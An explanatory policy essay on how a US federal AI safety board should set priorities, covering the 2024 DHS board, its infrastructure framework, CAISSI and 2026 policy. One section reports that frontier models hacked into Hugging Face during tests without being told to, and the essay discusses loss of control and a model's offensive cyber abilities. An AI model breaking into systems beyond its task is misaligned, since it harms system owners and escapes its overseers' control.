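# What a US Federal AI Safety Board Should Examine First

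## What a federal AI safety board is and why it has to choose

A federal AI safety board is a permanent or temporary body that the US government sets up to advise on, test or investigate the risks of artificial intelligence. The Department of Homeland Security convened the first with such a name, the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, in 2024. A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, took on a similar job in the autumn of 2026 ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI), and several bills in Congress would create permanent bodies. Such a board has a few dozen part-time members or a small staff. Hospitals, banks, power companies and government offices across the country all use AI, and the board cannot examine every use, so it has to decide what to examine first.

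The government's existing testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the Commerce Department. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). One director lost the job within days in April 2026, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute is now also its acting director.

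### Four kinds of body

A federal AI safety board can advise, investigate, evaluate or coordinate. Its powers determine much of its agenda in advance.

Advice is the weakest of these powers because its recipients can ignore it. One example is ANCHOR-CI, a framework for advisory groups at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that helps companies and civilian agencies defend their networks. Edwards (2026) reported in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* that CISA formed it so that government and industry would share more information and work together more closely on protecting infrastructure. Such a group can usefully examine problems its members meet in their own work, such as how a water utility should vet an AI tool before connecting it to the pumps. It would struggle to put the dangers of unreleased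 models first because developers don't have to show it those models.

The National Transportation Safety Board is the familiar American example of an investigative body. After a plane crash, its staff collect the wreckage, flight recorders and testimony, determine a probable cause, and recommend changes to regulators and manufacturers. This method gives firm knowledge of causes, but only after an event has happened and somebody has reported it. An AI board built the same way could not begin with a harm that has never happened. It would also depend on AI companies for evidence, because the logs of what a model did are usually stored on the companies' servers.

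CAISSI evaluates AI models by testing them for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Its mandate, set out on the page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* from its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is to make voluntary agreements with developers and concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover tests before and after release. CAISSI's staff can rank models by ability, but they learn little about how a particular hospital uses a model and get no inside information about developers that have not signed. Federal car safety officials have much more power. As ABC News noted, they crash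 vehicles into walls, publish the data and set national standards.

A coordinating body assigns work to existing agencies, so its reach depends on which agencies it includes. Trump formed one such body, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Forms 'Super Intelligence Force'*). CISA has been absent from public discussion of the task force, and experts warned that without the agency the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). CISA may still be involved. If it isn't, the task force could make infrastructure a priority but lack the officials who work with its operators.

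Many real bodies mix these powers. CAISSI also writes guidelines, for instance, and so advises as well as evaluates.

### Safety and security

AI safety means preventing harm that an AI system causes through its own behaviour or failure, while AI security means preventing attackers from stealing, manipulating or misusing one. Copying a company's model without permission, or using a model to break into a bank, is a security problem.

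The clearest recent example of a safety problem is a series of hacks in the second half of 2026 by frontier models, the most capable models of their time. CyberScoop's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026) reports that in one case, models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI software. In many of the reported cases, no human had asked the AI agent to break the law or hack anything to finish its task.

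The same event can fall under both headings. The intrusion was an ordinary break-in for Hugging Face, and better network defences were part of the remedy, but for the companies testing the models it was a failure to contain their own systems. The difference matters legally because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, makes a party criminally liable only if it specifically intended to access a computer without authorization. Congress wrote the statute with attackers in mind, and it fits poorly when nobody intended an attack.

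People also disagree about what went wrong. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the nonprofit Abundance Institute, told the House Oversight Committee in December that such incidents "trace back to human decisions" because people designed the test environments, issued the credentials and supervised the runs. He and METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, both partly blame companies that deliberately lowered their guardrails during tests. A board that accepted this account would start with the companies' testing procedures, while a board more worried about what the models do once the guardrails are down would start with the models. The two accounts are compatible, and a board with enough staff would look at both.

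Federal policy has moved from AI safety towards AI security. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, described "an apparent shift in focus" from safety under President Biden's 2023 executive order to security under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026. Trump had rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. A board that inherits the newer emphasis will tend to ask who might attack a system before it asks what the system might do on its own.

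### The candidates for first place

Four priorities recur in the boards and proposals of the past few years. One is critical infrastructure, the systems whose loss would seriously weaken national security, the economy or public health. Federal policy divides these systems into 16 sectors, including energy, water and financial services. A board that starts here would first identify the systems the country most needs, then examine how AI might damage them.

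Another is sector-specific deployment, meaning the risk from using AI in a particular setting rather than from the model itself. The same model may draft letters in one hospital department and suggest drug doses in another. Deployment overlaps with infrastructure, since an AI tool in a power grid's control room belongs to both. But an infrastructure agenda also covers outsiders who use AI to attack the grid, and a deployment agenda can cover settings such as hiring, where no vital system is at stake.

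In model evaluation, the board inspects the model itself, before or after its release. One dangerous ability found this way may matter for thousands of later uses. With incident reporting, the board collects accounts of events in which an AI system caused harm or materially raised the risk of it, perhaps including near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not), and uses the patterns it finds to guide its work. The quality of its information then depends on how good the rules are on who must report and what counts as an incident.

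### Grounds for ranking

The choice between such candidates usually depends on how likely a harm is, how large it would be, whether anyone could undo it, whether other agencies already deal with it, and whether the body could change anything.

Multiplying the probability of a failure by the damage it would cause gives its expected loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that one kind of AI failure has a 50% chance of happening in any year and would cost $20 million, while another has a one in 10,000 chance and would cost $1 trillion. Their expected yearly losses are $10 million and $100 million, so the rare disaster ranks first. If its chance is instead one in a million, its expected loss falls to $1 million and it ranks second. For a disaster that has never happened, there are no records to show which probability is right.

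Irreversibility can override this arithmetic, and it is a reason to examine some models early even when the probability of harm seems low. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters for anyone to download, and nobody can recall the model once copies are on thousands of machines. A faulty medical tool is easier to reverse because the company can withdraw it and doctors can go back to what they did before.

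The more likely risks are often less neglected. AI-assisted cyberattacks are likely, so much of the government already works on them. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives cyber tasks to the Treasury, the Pentagon, the National Security Agency, CISA and the White House budget office, most with deadlines of 30 or 60 days. A new board that also put cyberattacks first might add little, unless it found work that none of those agencies was doing.

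Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside its operators' limits and they cannot promptly stop it. The harm could be very large and perhaps permanent, and fewer offices have this risk as their main task. However, people disagree sharply about how likely it is, and a board without access to the developers could do little about it. The June order does not compel developers to give access. They may volunteer a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and the order expressly creates no licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria cover too few models, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so the government has more leverage than the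 order alone suggests.

CAISSI's preference for "demonstrable" risks is one reasonable way for a tiny staff to resolve these conflicts, because testers work on what they can measure. But dangers for which nobody has yet devised a good test will tend to be examined later. Safety hardly featured in the priorities that NIST (2026) presented in March for the centre, then called CAISI. The five focus areas were the spread of AI through the economy, international conditions for its adoption, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection of American AI from adversaries. The staff's work has been broader than that list. NIST has since published the centre's practices for handling incidents while developers train and evaluate models, which are much closer to the problem of the 2026 hacks.

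### The federal offices that matter

Three parts of the government hold most of the relevant expertise. Homeland Security has CISA, which has ties to infrastructure operators. CISA is rebuilding after staff cuts and plans to focus more sharply on threats to critical infrastructure (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). Commerce has NIST and, within it, CAISI, which began as the AI Safety Institute. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's codebreaking and signals intelligence agency, has the classified expertise. Under the June order, its director decides which systems count as "covered frontier models" based only on their cyber ability, so a model with alarming biological knowledge but limited hacking ability would not be covered. The NSA also plans to reorganise into five mission centres, including one for AI (DiMolfetta,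 2026, *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers*).

The White House has been building closer ties with CAISSI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, described a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials there. In November two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the centre might soften its findings to suit the industry, while others expect it to gain prominence and perhaps money. The AP story also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking in August why it no longer released reports on the safety of particular AI systems. NIST still produces guidance, and is taking public comments until February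 22, 2027 on a draft about measuring how far AI increases what people can do. The missing model reports are the more serious loss for a board that would rely on CAISSI's work.

### Congress in December 2026

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that in September no bill had enough support to advance. House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies could regulate themselves, and Trump called the alarm about AI a "hoax".

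After the November elections, Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January. They argue that the speed of AI development demands action, the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026). They plan bills on independent testing of advanced models, companies' liability and the electricity costs of data centres, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Trump's opposition makes these bills hard to enact, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Supporters could instead attach AI provisions to bills that Congress must pass every year. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, thought legislation was more likely than most people expect.

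Controlling a committee gives a party some powers without any new law, including the power to compel testimony. Even before the election, Democratic House committee leaders asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to report cases in which their AI tools had acted in ways the designers did not intend. At the December hearing that CyberScoop covered, Democrats promised investigations and new rules. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, wanted to know first where existing laws fall short. He doubted the value of a regulation that takes two or three years to write, because the technology will have changed by then. That objection applies more to detailed rules in a statute than to a standing board, whose members could revise their priorities every few months.

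Lawmakers who want federal oversight also disagree about where to put it. Among the bills before Congress in September, one would make the Commerce Department responsible for AI safety, another would place a testing programme in the Energy Department, and a third would let Homeland Security order a model to be shut down. Representative Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who co-wrote the Commerce bill, defended that choice by saying the work would be visible to the public there, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus".

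## The Homeland Security board of 2024: critical infrastructure first

The Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board began as a paragraph in the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. Biden directed the Secretary of Homeland Security to set up an advisory committee of AI experts from companies, universities and government. The paragraph appears under the heading "Managing AI in Critical Infrastructure and in Cybersecurity". Biden set the committee's priority before it had any members, as "improving security, resilience, and incident response related to AI usage in critical infrastructure".

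### Why infrastructure came first

The order divided responsibility for the risks of AI among several departments. Commerce, through NIST, would write guidelines for testing the most capable models. The Energy Department would build tools to check whether a model's output could pose nuclear, biological or chemical threats, among others. Homeland Security would study how people might misuse AI to make such weapons. It would also help protect infrastructure, which was the board's part of the work. The board's narrow remit made sense because other offices were supposed to examine the models themselves, but it would make less sense for a board that had to work alone.

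Homeland Security's legal responsibilities also favored starting with critical infrastructure. The department is responsible for its overall security and resilience nationwide, according to the launch announcement reprinted in SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024). Federal News Network's *DHS fills out AI safety board with big tech execs* reports that CISA already led much of the department's work on AI security. CISA, the Coast Guard and the Transportation Security Administration were also assessing how AI might cause failures or help attackers. The department had no comparable authority over AI developers, so a board that began with unreleased models would have advised an official who could do little about them.

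The Department of Homeland Security's threat assessment for 2024 also warned that AI tools could make cyberattacks on pipelines, railways and other infrastructure larger, faster and harder to detect, and that China was developing AI that could weaken American cyber defences. Alejandro Mayorkas, then Secretary of Homeland Security, said that unsafe AI in critical infrastructure "can be devastating" (Morris, 2024).

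Sixteen sectors are still a lot for one advisory board to cover, and at least one 2024 proposal argued for a shorter list.

### The board's members and powers

Homeland Security announced the board on April 26, 2024, with 22 members. Thirteen ran companies. Ten of these were technology companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon Web Services, IBM, Nvidia, AMD, Cisco and Adobe), and the others were Delta Air Lines, Occidental Petroleum and the defence contractor Northrop Grumman. Three members were public officials (the governor of Maryland, the mayor of Seattle and the White House science adviser), three led civil rights or civil liberties groups, and two were scholars. The last was Rumman Chowdhury, head of Humane Intelligence, which evaluates AI systems. No hospital, bank, water utility or electricity company had a seat, although the board's advice was also for them.

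Under DHS's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024), the board could have up to 35 members, and its duties were "solely advisory in nature". Mayorkas chaired it without a vote. He appointed members for two-year terms and could dismiss them at any time. Every two years, the Secretary would have to decide whether to extend the board.

Mayorkas exempted the board from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, citing the "sensitive nature of the subject matter". The act normally requires advisory committees to meet in public and release their papers. Members joined as representatives of outside interests, not as special government employees, who are subject to federal conflict-of-interest law. Both choices probably made it easier to recruit chief executives and get them to discuss weaknesses in their systems, but they also made it harder for outsiders to check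 whose advice the department was taking.

The board's initial tasks were to give infrastructure operators and the Secretary practical recommendations for adopting AI safely, and to create a forum where the department, operators and AI companies could share information about security risks. Members first met in early May, and the department planned quarterly meetings after that. The day after the first meeting, Mayorkas said at the RSA Conference, a cybersecurity event in San Francisco, that members had told him the civil rights and civil liberties implications of AI "really are part and parcel of safety". He also thought the board could do a lot to make different AI rules and guidelines consistent with each other, according to GovCIO Media's *DHS AI Board Sees Civil Rights as ‘Part and Parcel’*.

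The department did not have to publish minutes, so the best public evidence of what the members did is the document they helped write. According to Biometric Update's *DHS releases framework for the use of AI in critical infrastructure*, the document grew out of issues they raised at the May meeting.

### Three ways AI can endanger a service

The document builds on CISA's three categories of AI risk to critical infrastructure: attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and failures in the design or implementation of AI.

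A power grid shows how they differ. Supply and demand on a grid have to match from moment to moment, or equipment begins to shut itself off to avoid damage. Imagine a grid operator that buys an AI tool to predict demand and recommend how much each power station should generate. One winter evening the real demand is 33,000 megawatts, and the operator has prepared only 30,000. Parts of the region lose power. (The tool and the figures are invented.)

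In an attack using AI, the AI tool may work perfectly. Criminals could use a language model to write a convincing email to an engineer, steal a password, and shut down a power station. This could happen even to a grid operator that has never bought any AI. The main defences are ordinary network security and staff who can recognise a fraudulent message.

In an attack targeting an AI system, somebody might feed the tool false meter readings or tamper with the data its developer used to train it, so that it predicts 30,000 megawatts when it should predict 33,000. The operator's network could look normal throughout, so engineers would have to check the tool's inputs against another source to catch the attack.

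A failure of design or implementation can happen without an attacker. If the developer trained the tool on a run of mild winters, it might underestimate how much heating people use in a severe cold snap, which would be a design failure. An implementation failure could occur if the operator let a sound tool control power stations directly when the developer had built it only to give advice. Testing in unusual conditions might catch the faulty forecast, and careful installation would prevent the misuse.

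These blackouts look identical to customers, but the categories are useful because each kind requires investigators to examine different evidence and different people to make the repairs. The categories also cover both AI security (the two kinds of attack) and AI safety (the failures). A board with "security" in its name can easily neglect the failures because they involve no enemy.

The hacks of 2026 do not fit neatly into these categories. The Hugging Face break-in was both an attack using AI and a failure of design or implementation. If an agency gave each category to a separate team, neither team might take charge. A board that began with power and water companies would probably have learned of the problem late, because it started in the developers' own tests.

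### The framework and its five groups

Homeland Security released the "Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure" on November 14, 2024. The board had identified a need for clear guidance on what each layer of the AI supply chain should do, according to the department's announcement, reprinted as Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024). The framework therefore divides the duties among five groups. They cover computing environments, model design, data, deployment and monitoring. The law firm Alston & Bird summarised the main recommendations for each group, many of which apply easily to the imaginary grid tool.

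Cloud and compute providers, whose computers run much AI, should scan their systems for weaknesses, or let customers do so, and report what they find through the industry's standard procedures. They should also work with customers on backups, so that essential services keep running if part of the system fails. The grid operator would want one because a data centre can fail during peak demand. Providers should give customers a clear way to report suspicious activity, where appropriate through existing channels such as information sharing and analysis centres, the industry groups in which companies warn each other about threats.

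AI developers have some of the most demanding duties. They should have a strategy for identifying model abilities in cybersecurity, the physical and life sciences, and autonomous activity that could affect infrastructure. They should test their models' reliability under normal conditions and a wide range of others. Such testing might have revealed the grid tool's trouble with cold snaps. They should respect people's legal rights and privacy when they handle data, and try to make their models helpful, accurate, unbiased and transparent. They should also give infrastructure customers what they need to assess the risks themselves. Some of these duties amount to model evaluation, so the agenda included evaluating models even though it started with infrastructure.

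Infrastructure owners and operators should involve people in any consequential decision that could harm the infrastructure. They should also bring senior executives into key decisions and be open with the public about how they use AI to provide services. In the grid example, an engineer might have to approve any large change in generation. That protects customers only if the engineer has the time and information to disagree with the tool. Approval could become a formality if the tool has been right every evening for two years and the engineer has half a minute to decide.

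Civil society has less direct influence over an AI tool in a control room. It should educate policymakers and the public about AI, help developers write practical standards, and propose values and safeguards that protect privacy and civil rights. The public sector should support people in emergencies, use AI to improve public services, and fund programmes for responsible AI. It should also make sure private companies protect people's rights, and avoid using AI in discriminatory ways itself.

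Much of the rest of the document is ordinary security practice that could have been recommended without AI, such as planning for incidents, vetting suppliers and strengthening networks. But a list of what developers and cloud providers should offer would help a small utility that may not know what to ask the company selling it a forecasting tool. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) welcomed the guidance as "targeted and practical".

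### What "voluntary" meant

No company had to follow the framework or tell the government whether it did, and the department could not fine a developer for skipping the reliability tests. If the grid failed in a cold snap, the developer and the operator would each have neglected a responsibility listed in the framework, but it did not specify who should pay for the damage.

Mayorkas was counting on example and persuasion. Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure* reports him saying that all 23 members (the board had grown by one) supported the practices, and that he expected them to adopt the guidelines and encourage others to follow. That was a reasonable plan for developers and cloud providers, because the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon's cloud division were on the board, and adoption by a few companies would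 cover a large share of the market. Persuasion would be slower among the thousands of separate utilities and hospitals, where few managers had any connection with the board.

Biden's plan for binding rules relied on a different document from the board's framework. His order gave Homeland Security 180 days to write AI safety guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators, drawing on NIST's general framework for managing AI risks. White House officials then had 240 days to coordinate steps towards making the guidelines mandatory, in whole or in part. The department released the guidelines on April 29, 2024, before the board had met, in a package that also included a report on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (DHS (2024) linked to both). The 240 days ran out on December 25, less than four weeks before Donald Trump returned to office and rescinded the order.

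### The dispute over the members

Complaints about the board's membership began with its launch. The Associated Press wrote in *Tech CEOs Altman, Nadella, Pichai and others join government AI safety board* (2024) that "corporate executives dominate", although it also mentioned the civil rights advocates and public officials. Federal News Network noted that the heads of the four major US AI companies would now be directly involved in advising on the department's AI policies for all 16 sectors. Those companies had already founded their own body, the Frontier Model Forum, to develop standards for AI models.

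Joseph Thacker, a security researcher and AI engineer at the software security company AppOmni, made the most specific objection. In ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation*, he saw "a large conflict of interest" in appointing companies that sell closed models, whose trained parameters they don't release. He said such companies could recommend against open models "for 'safety reasons'" and profit from the result. But he also thought the board could spread useful knowledge about how AI systems work and help developers and operators cooperate.

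In reply, Mayorkas told reporters that it had been "very important" to include the main developers of such a powerful tool, according to Shepardson's *US Homeland Security names AI safety, security advisory board*. He added that the board would focus on practical solutions rather than theory. Asked about criticism of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he said he had "no hesitation" about the appointment (FedScoop's *DHS launches safety and security board focused on AI and critical infrastructure*). In November he said he had chosen members to represent each part of the AI ecosystem, according to Government Technology's *DHS Issues Guidance on Adopting AI in Critical Infrastructure*.

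The reply answers the objection that executives should not have been on the board. Developers know things about their models that nobody in government knew in 2024, and an advisory board without them would have been guessing about those things. But the reply doesn't answer Thacker's complaint that the board included one kind of developer but not another, or explain why an infrastructure board had no hospitals or electricity companies.

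Mayorkas deliberately left out social media companies, which do not belong to the 16 sectors. He told FedScoop that they were "a discrete line of endeavor" outside the board's central concern. Yet when a reporter on the same press call asked about AI-generated robocalls that had imitated Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary, he said the incident was why the board was needed (The Record's *DHS announces AI safety board with OpenAI founder*). Robocalls travel over telephone networks, which are critical infrastructure, but the same recording posted on a social media site could fall outside the board's remit.

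### Did the members shape the priorities?

Biden had already chosen the board's main subject, and the risk categories came from CISA. The members' influence should therefore show mainly in the details of the framework, where the evidence is mixed.

Industry helped to write the guidelines. Mayorkas said companies were "intensely engaged" and had helped make them practical. One sentence about the role of government reads like a compromise. It recommends that laws "help drive innovation", harmonise different legal requirements and "simplify compliance", as one would expect from companies that must answer to many regulators. But it begins with the protection of "individuals' fundamental rights", and it also recommends that lawmakers clarify how companies should report incidents.

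The civil rights members seem to have had more influence than their numbers would suggest. The "Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure" tells public bodies to avoid using AI in ways that discriminate or invade privacy, and says they "should not fund discriminatory technologies". Those instructions are unusual in a document about protecting critical infrastructure. They fit what Mayorkas heard at the first meeting, and what Maya Wiley, the head of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, had said when she joined. But the members may not have caused the wording, because Biden's order was full of similar language and the department might have included it anyway.

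The published duties give little support to Thacker's fear. None of the duties Alston & Bird listed discourages open models, and the developers on the board endorsed a duty to look for dangerous abilities in their own products. Homeland Security was using an open-source model in a trial of AI summaries for investigators, and praised its flexibility. Thacker's concern could still apply less directly, because even neutral duties may favour large companies, which can more easily afford extensive testing and customer support than a small group that publishes a model for free.

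An advisory board could not have made the framework's duties binding, whoever sat on it, so their voluntary status does not prove that the executives got their way. Members could, however, have recommended that the government make the duties binding. The text encourages the use of law and regulation to advance AI standards, but the duties remained requests. In a statement in IBM's *DHS*, Arvind Krishna, the company's chief executive and a board member, called the framework "a powerful tool" for guiding responsible deployment. Companies that find the voluntary framework useful may find a binding version less useful.

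### How the board ended

Mayorkas knew when he presented the framework that the next administration might close the board. "I certainly hope it persists", he said. Two months later, on January 20, 2025, the day Trump took office, Acting Secretary Benjamine Huffman immediately ended all memberships of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including the board's. His memo cited a "commitment to eliminating the misuse of resources", according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members* (2025).

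The board still existed on paper, and a Secretary could have appointed new members. In a January 29 letter, a senator on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) accepted that every president may choose advisers but called the dismissals "brash and shortsighted". The senator urged the new Secretary, Kristi Noem, to reinstate the members or appoint qualified replacements. In February, Trump signed Executive Order 14217, which told his senior advisers to identify advisory committees that the government could do without. Homeland Security then closed eight bodies, including the AI board, effective March 7, 2025. The official record, DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025), contains no criticism of the board's work and no reason specific to the board.

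The same list of closures included the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, where officials and infrastructure companies had discussed threats of every kind. The department therefore lost this broader forum as well as its AI advisers. CISA's new ANCHOR-CI groups do similar work.

The board lasted less than nine months from its launch to the dismissal of its members. Because it needed no new law, Mayorkas could create it quickly and his successors could close it just as quickly. A board created by statute would have taken longer to set up, but a Secretary could not have abolished it with a two-page notice.

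### What remains in 2026

Mayorkas predicted that the framework "will endure" whatever happened to the board. The framework and the guidelines of April 2024 both still exist, and since neither was binding, there was nothing for Trump to repeal. It is unclear how many operators still use either. The department meant the framework to be a living document, as WaterISAC told water utilities in *DHS Unveils Framework for the Safe and Secure Deployment of AI* (2024), but the board that might have kept it up to date is gone. AI agents have become far more capable since 2024, so guidance on what an operator may safely let them do needs revision more than most guidance does.

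The April guidelines drew on NIST's risk management framework. NIST published that framework before Biden signed his order, so the framework never depended on the order or the board.

Trump's order of June 2026 also calls for protecting critical infrastructure. It emphasises defence against cyberattacks, starting with national security, military and civilian government systems, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Like the 2024 framework, it relies on voluntary cooperation with industry, which Alston & Bird described as the administration's consistent approach. The older guidance is more useful to an operator worried about a tool that fails on its own, such as a forecast that goes wrong in a cold snap, but no board is now responsible for improving it.

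## A 2024 proposal to narrow the agenda

About a week after Homeland Security announced its AI board, Matthew Mittelsteadt proposed three first steps for it in a commentary for Federal News Network. Mittelsteadt, a technologist at George Mason University's market-oriented Mercatus Center, argued that the board should concentrate on the most essential services, put cyber risk ahead of other dangers, and find out what was keeping useful AI out of infrastructure.

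### A shorter list of sectors

Mittelsteadt argued that the board's 22 members could hardly give useful advice on all 16 critical sectors, especially about a technology that was changing so fast. The sectors make up well over half of the US economy and, by his account, include ride-hailing, cosmetics, shops and casinos. He also argued that they differ greatly in importance, since a city can manage for a month without its casinos but not without water. He therefore proposed that the board start with the grid, water, energy, planes, trains and hospitals, and warned that even these would take a lot of work.

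The breadth of the sectors and the shortage of attention are hard to dispute. The claim about importance is right about casinos, but it does not justify his particular list. He left out banks and telephone networks without explaining why, although a country would be in serious trouble if its payments stopped for a week. Choosing whole sectors is also an imprecise way to narrow an agenda. The list includes a water plant that serves 900 people but not a clearing house that settles payments for hundreds of banks.

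Mittelsteadt complained that federal policy had stayed this broad despite the advice of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up to devise a strategy against major cyberattacks. The commission's proposed method was more precise than his because it singled out individual organisations (Cyberspace Solarium Commission, 2020). Officials would first list the functions the country cannot do without, such as supporting the military, distributing goods, and protecting human life on a large scale. They would then identify the systems behind those functions and designate the organisations that run them as "systemically important critical infrastructure". The President would publish the names of the organisations but keep the systems secret.

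A designated company would have to join government information-sharing programmes and certify that it met security standards. In return, it would get intelligence about threats, faster federal help after an attack, and protection from lawsuits if a foreign state, terrorist organisation or designated criminal group attacked its systems. It would lose the legal protection if it had not made a good-faith effort to meet its duties. President Obama's Executive Order 13636 had already led to a list of especially important infrastructure, but being listed brought no new duties or help.

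Congress accepted the idea of listing systemically important infrastructure more readily than the obligations and benefits meant to accompany it. Representative John Katko introduced a bill in October 2021 that would have let CISA's director designate such infrastructure, but the R Street Institute (2021), a think tank, pointed out that it lacked the liability protection and certification standards. In 2024 President Biden told CISA to identify "systemically important entities" in each sector, again without specifying their obligations or benefits. The commission's successor group, CSC 2.0, put this gap first in its *Top 10 Recommendations for the Incoming Administration and Congress* (2024), arguing that the country "cannot protect everything, everywhere, all at once". Many infrastructure sectors disliked the idea, according to the law firm Wiley's *After the Cyberspace Solarium Commission’s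 Successful Run, What’s Left to Do?*.

An article in Lawfare gave another reason to narrow the field. Russia and China, America's most capable adversaries, look for the targets where an attack would do the most damage, so defenders should concentrate on the same places. This argument works well for AI security but is weaker for AI safety, because accidental failures aren't aimed at particular targets. A badly designed forecasting tool may fail at a small utility that no foreign state would bother to attack.

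### Suppliers outside the list

A short list can also miss the companies that essential services depend on. For example, a board might examine a hospital's AI tool for reading scans and find it sound. But the tool might run on one company's cloud servers, use a second company's model, and receive patient records through a third company's software. A list limited to hospitals would leave out all three companies, even though a bad update at any of them could stop the tool.

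The Cyberspace Solarium Commission had noticed a version of this problem. When the government asked companies what intelligence they needed, each company reported the gaps it could see, and the government missed the shared technology and outside services that a clever attacker would target. Obama's order had excluded commercial information technology. PubKGroup reported that members of Congress later discussed whether to count cloud providers as systemically important.

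The objection justifies changing how a board uses a short list, but not abandoning the list. Members could start with hospitals and the grid, then trace each service back to its suppliers. The commission's method allows for this because it designates whoever runs the vital system, whatever their sector. Mittelsteadt's list would need the extra step. Tracing suppliers matters more for AI than for most technologies because the same few developers supply models to every sector.

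The Homeland Security board never adopted the proposal's shorter list. Its framework kept all 16 critical infrastructure sectors and assigned duties by role, with separate duties for cloud providers and for AI developers. This covered the suppliers but gave no guidance on which services to examine first.

### Cyber risk first

Mittelsteadt put cyber risk first. Software has bugs that somebody will exploit, so he considered this one of the few AI dangers that Americans were "all but guaranteed to experience". He thought the board had time to prepare because novel AI threats had "yet to emerge in force". He cited a report in which OpenAI and Microsoft found that hostile groups were trying out AI but had succeeded only with simple uses such as research and deceptive emails. He proposed that the board use this time to write basic security advice, look for gaps and overlaps in existing cyber rules,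 and check whether federal agencies had enough resources.

This argument is mostly about probability. Mittelsteadt did not compare the damage from cyberattacks with that from other AI failures, so a reader could accept everything he wrote and still put a rarer but much worse danger first.

His premise about timing was reasonable in 2024, but it no longer holds. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Anthropic did not release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to a small number of organisations, mainly large technology companies, so that they could repair their software first (IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026)). The British government's AI Security Institute judged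 the model a step up from earlier ones, with significant improvement in simulated attacks with many steps (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). It completed one of these attacks in full in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done even once.

Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence in June and separated two skills that an attacker needs: finding a flaw and writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the system's owner has not allowed.

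The evidence was strong for exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. Some of the scepticism came from comparisons that used an earlier, weaker version of the model, or tests on which the best models already scored close to the maximum.

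The evidence about finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 large organisations reported serious flaws at a rate 262% above their 2025 average, but they had also begun spending far more on looking for them. The widely used data-transfer software curl was a better test because its maintainers had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at this work, and that the new one mainly saved people time by raising fewer false alarms and identifying serious flaws more accurately.

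None of this shows that criminals or foreign states were attacking more often. The best evidence for that is Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). According to Greig (2026), in *Google*, it found that attackers exploited 141 of the newly disclosed flaws between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, which makes the monthly rate about two-thirds higher. In November the FBI warned of a Chinese tool that automates much of a break-in and that attackers had used in dozens of real cases in Japan, South Korea and the United States (Greig and Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*).

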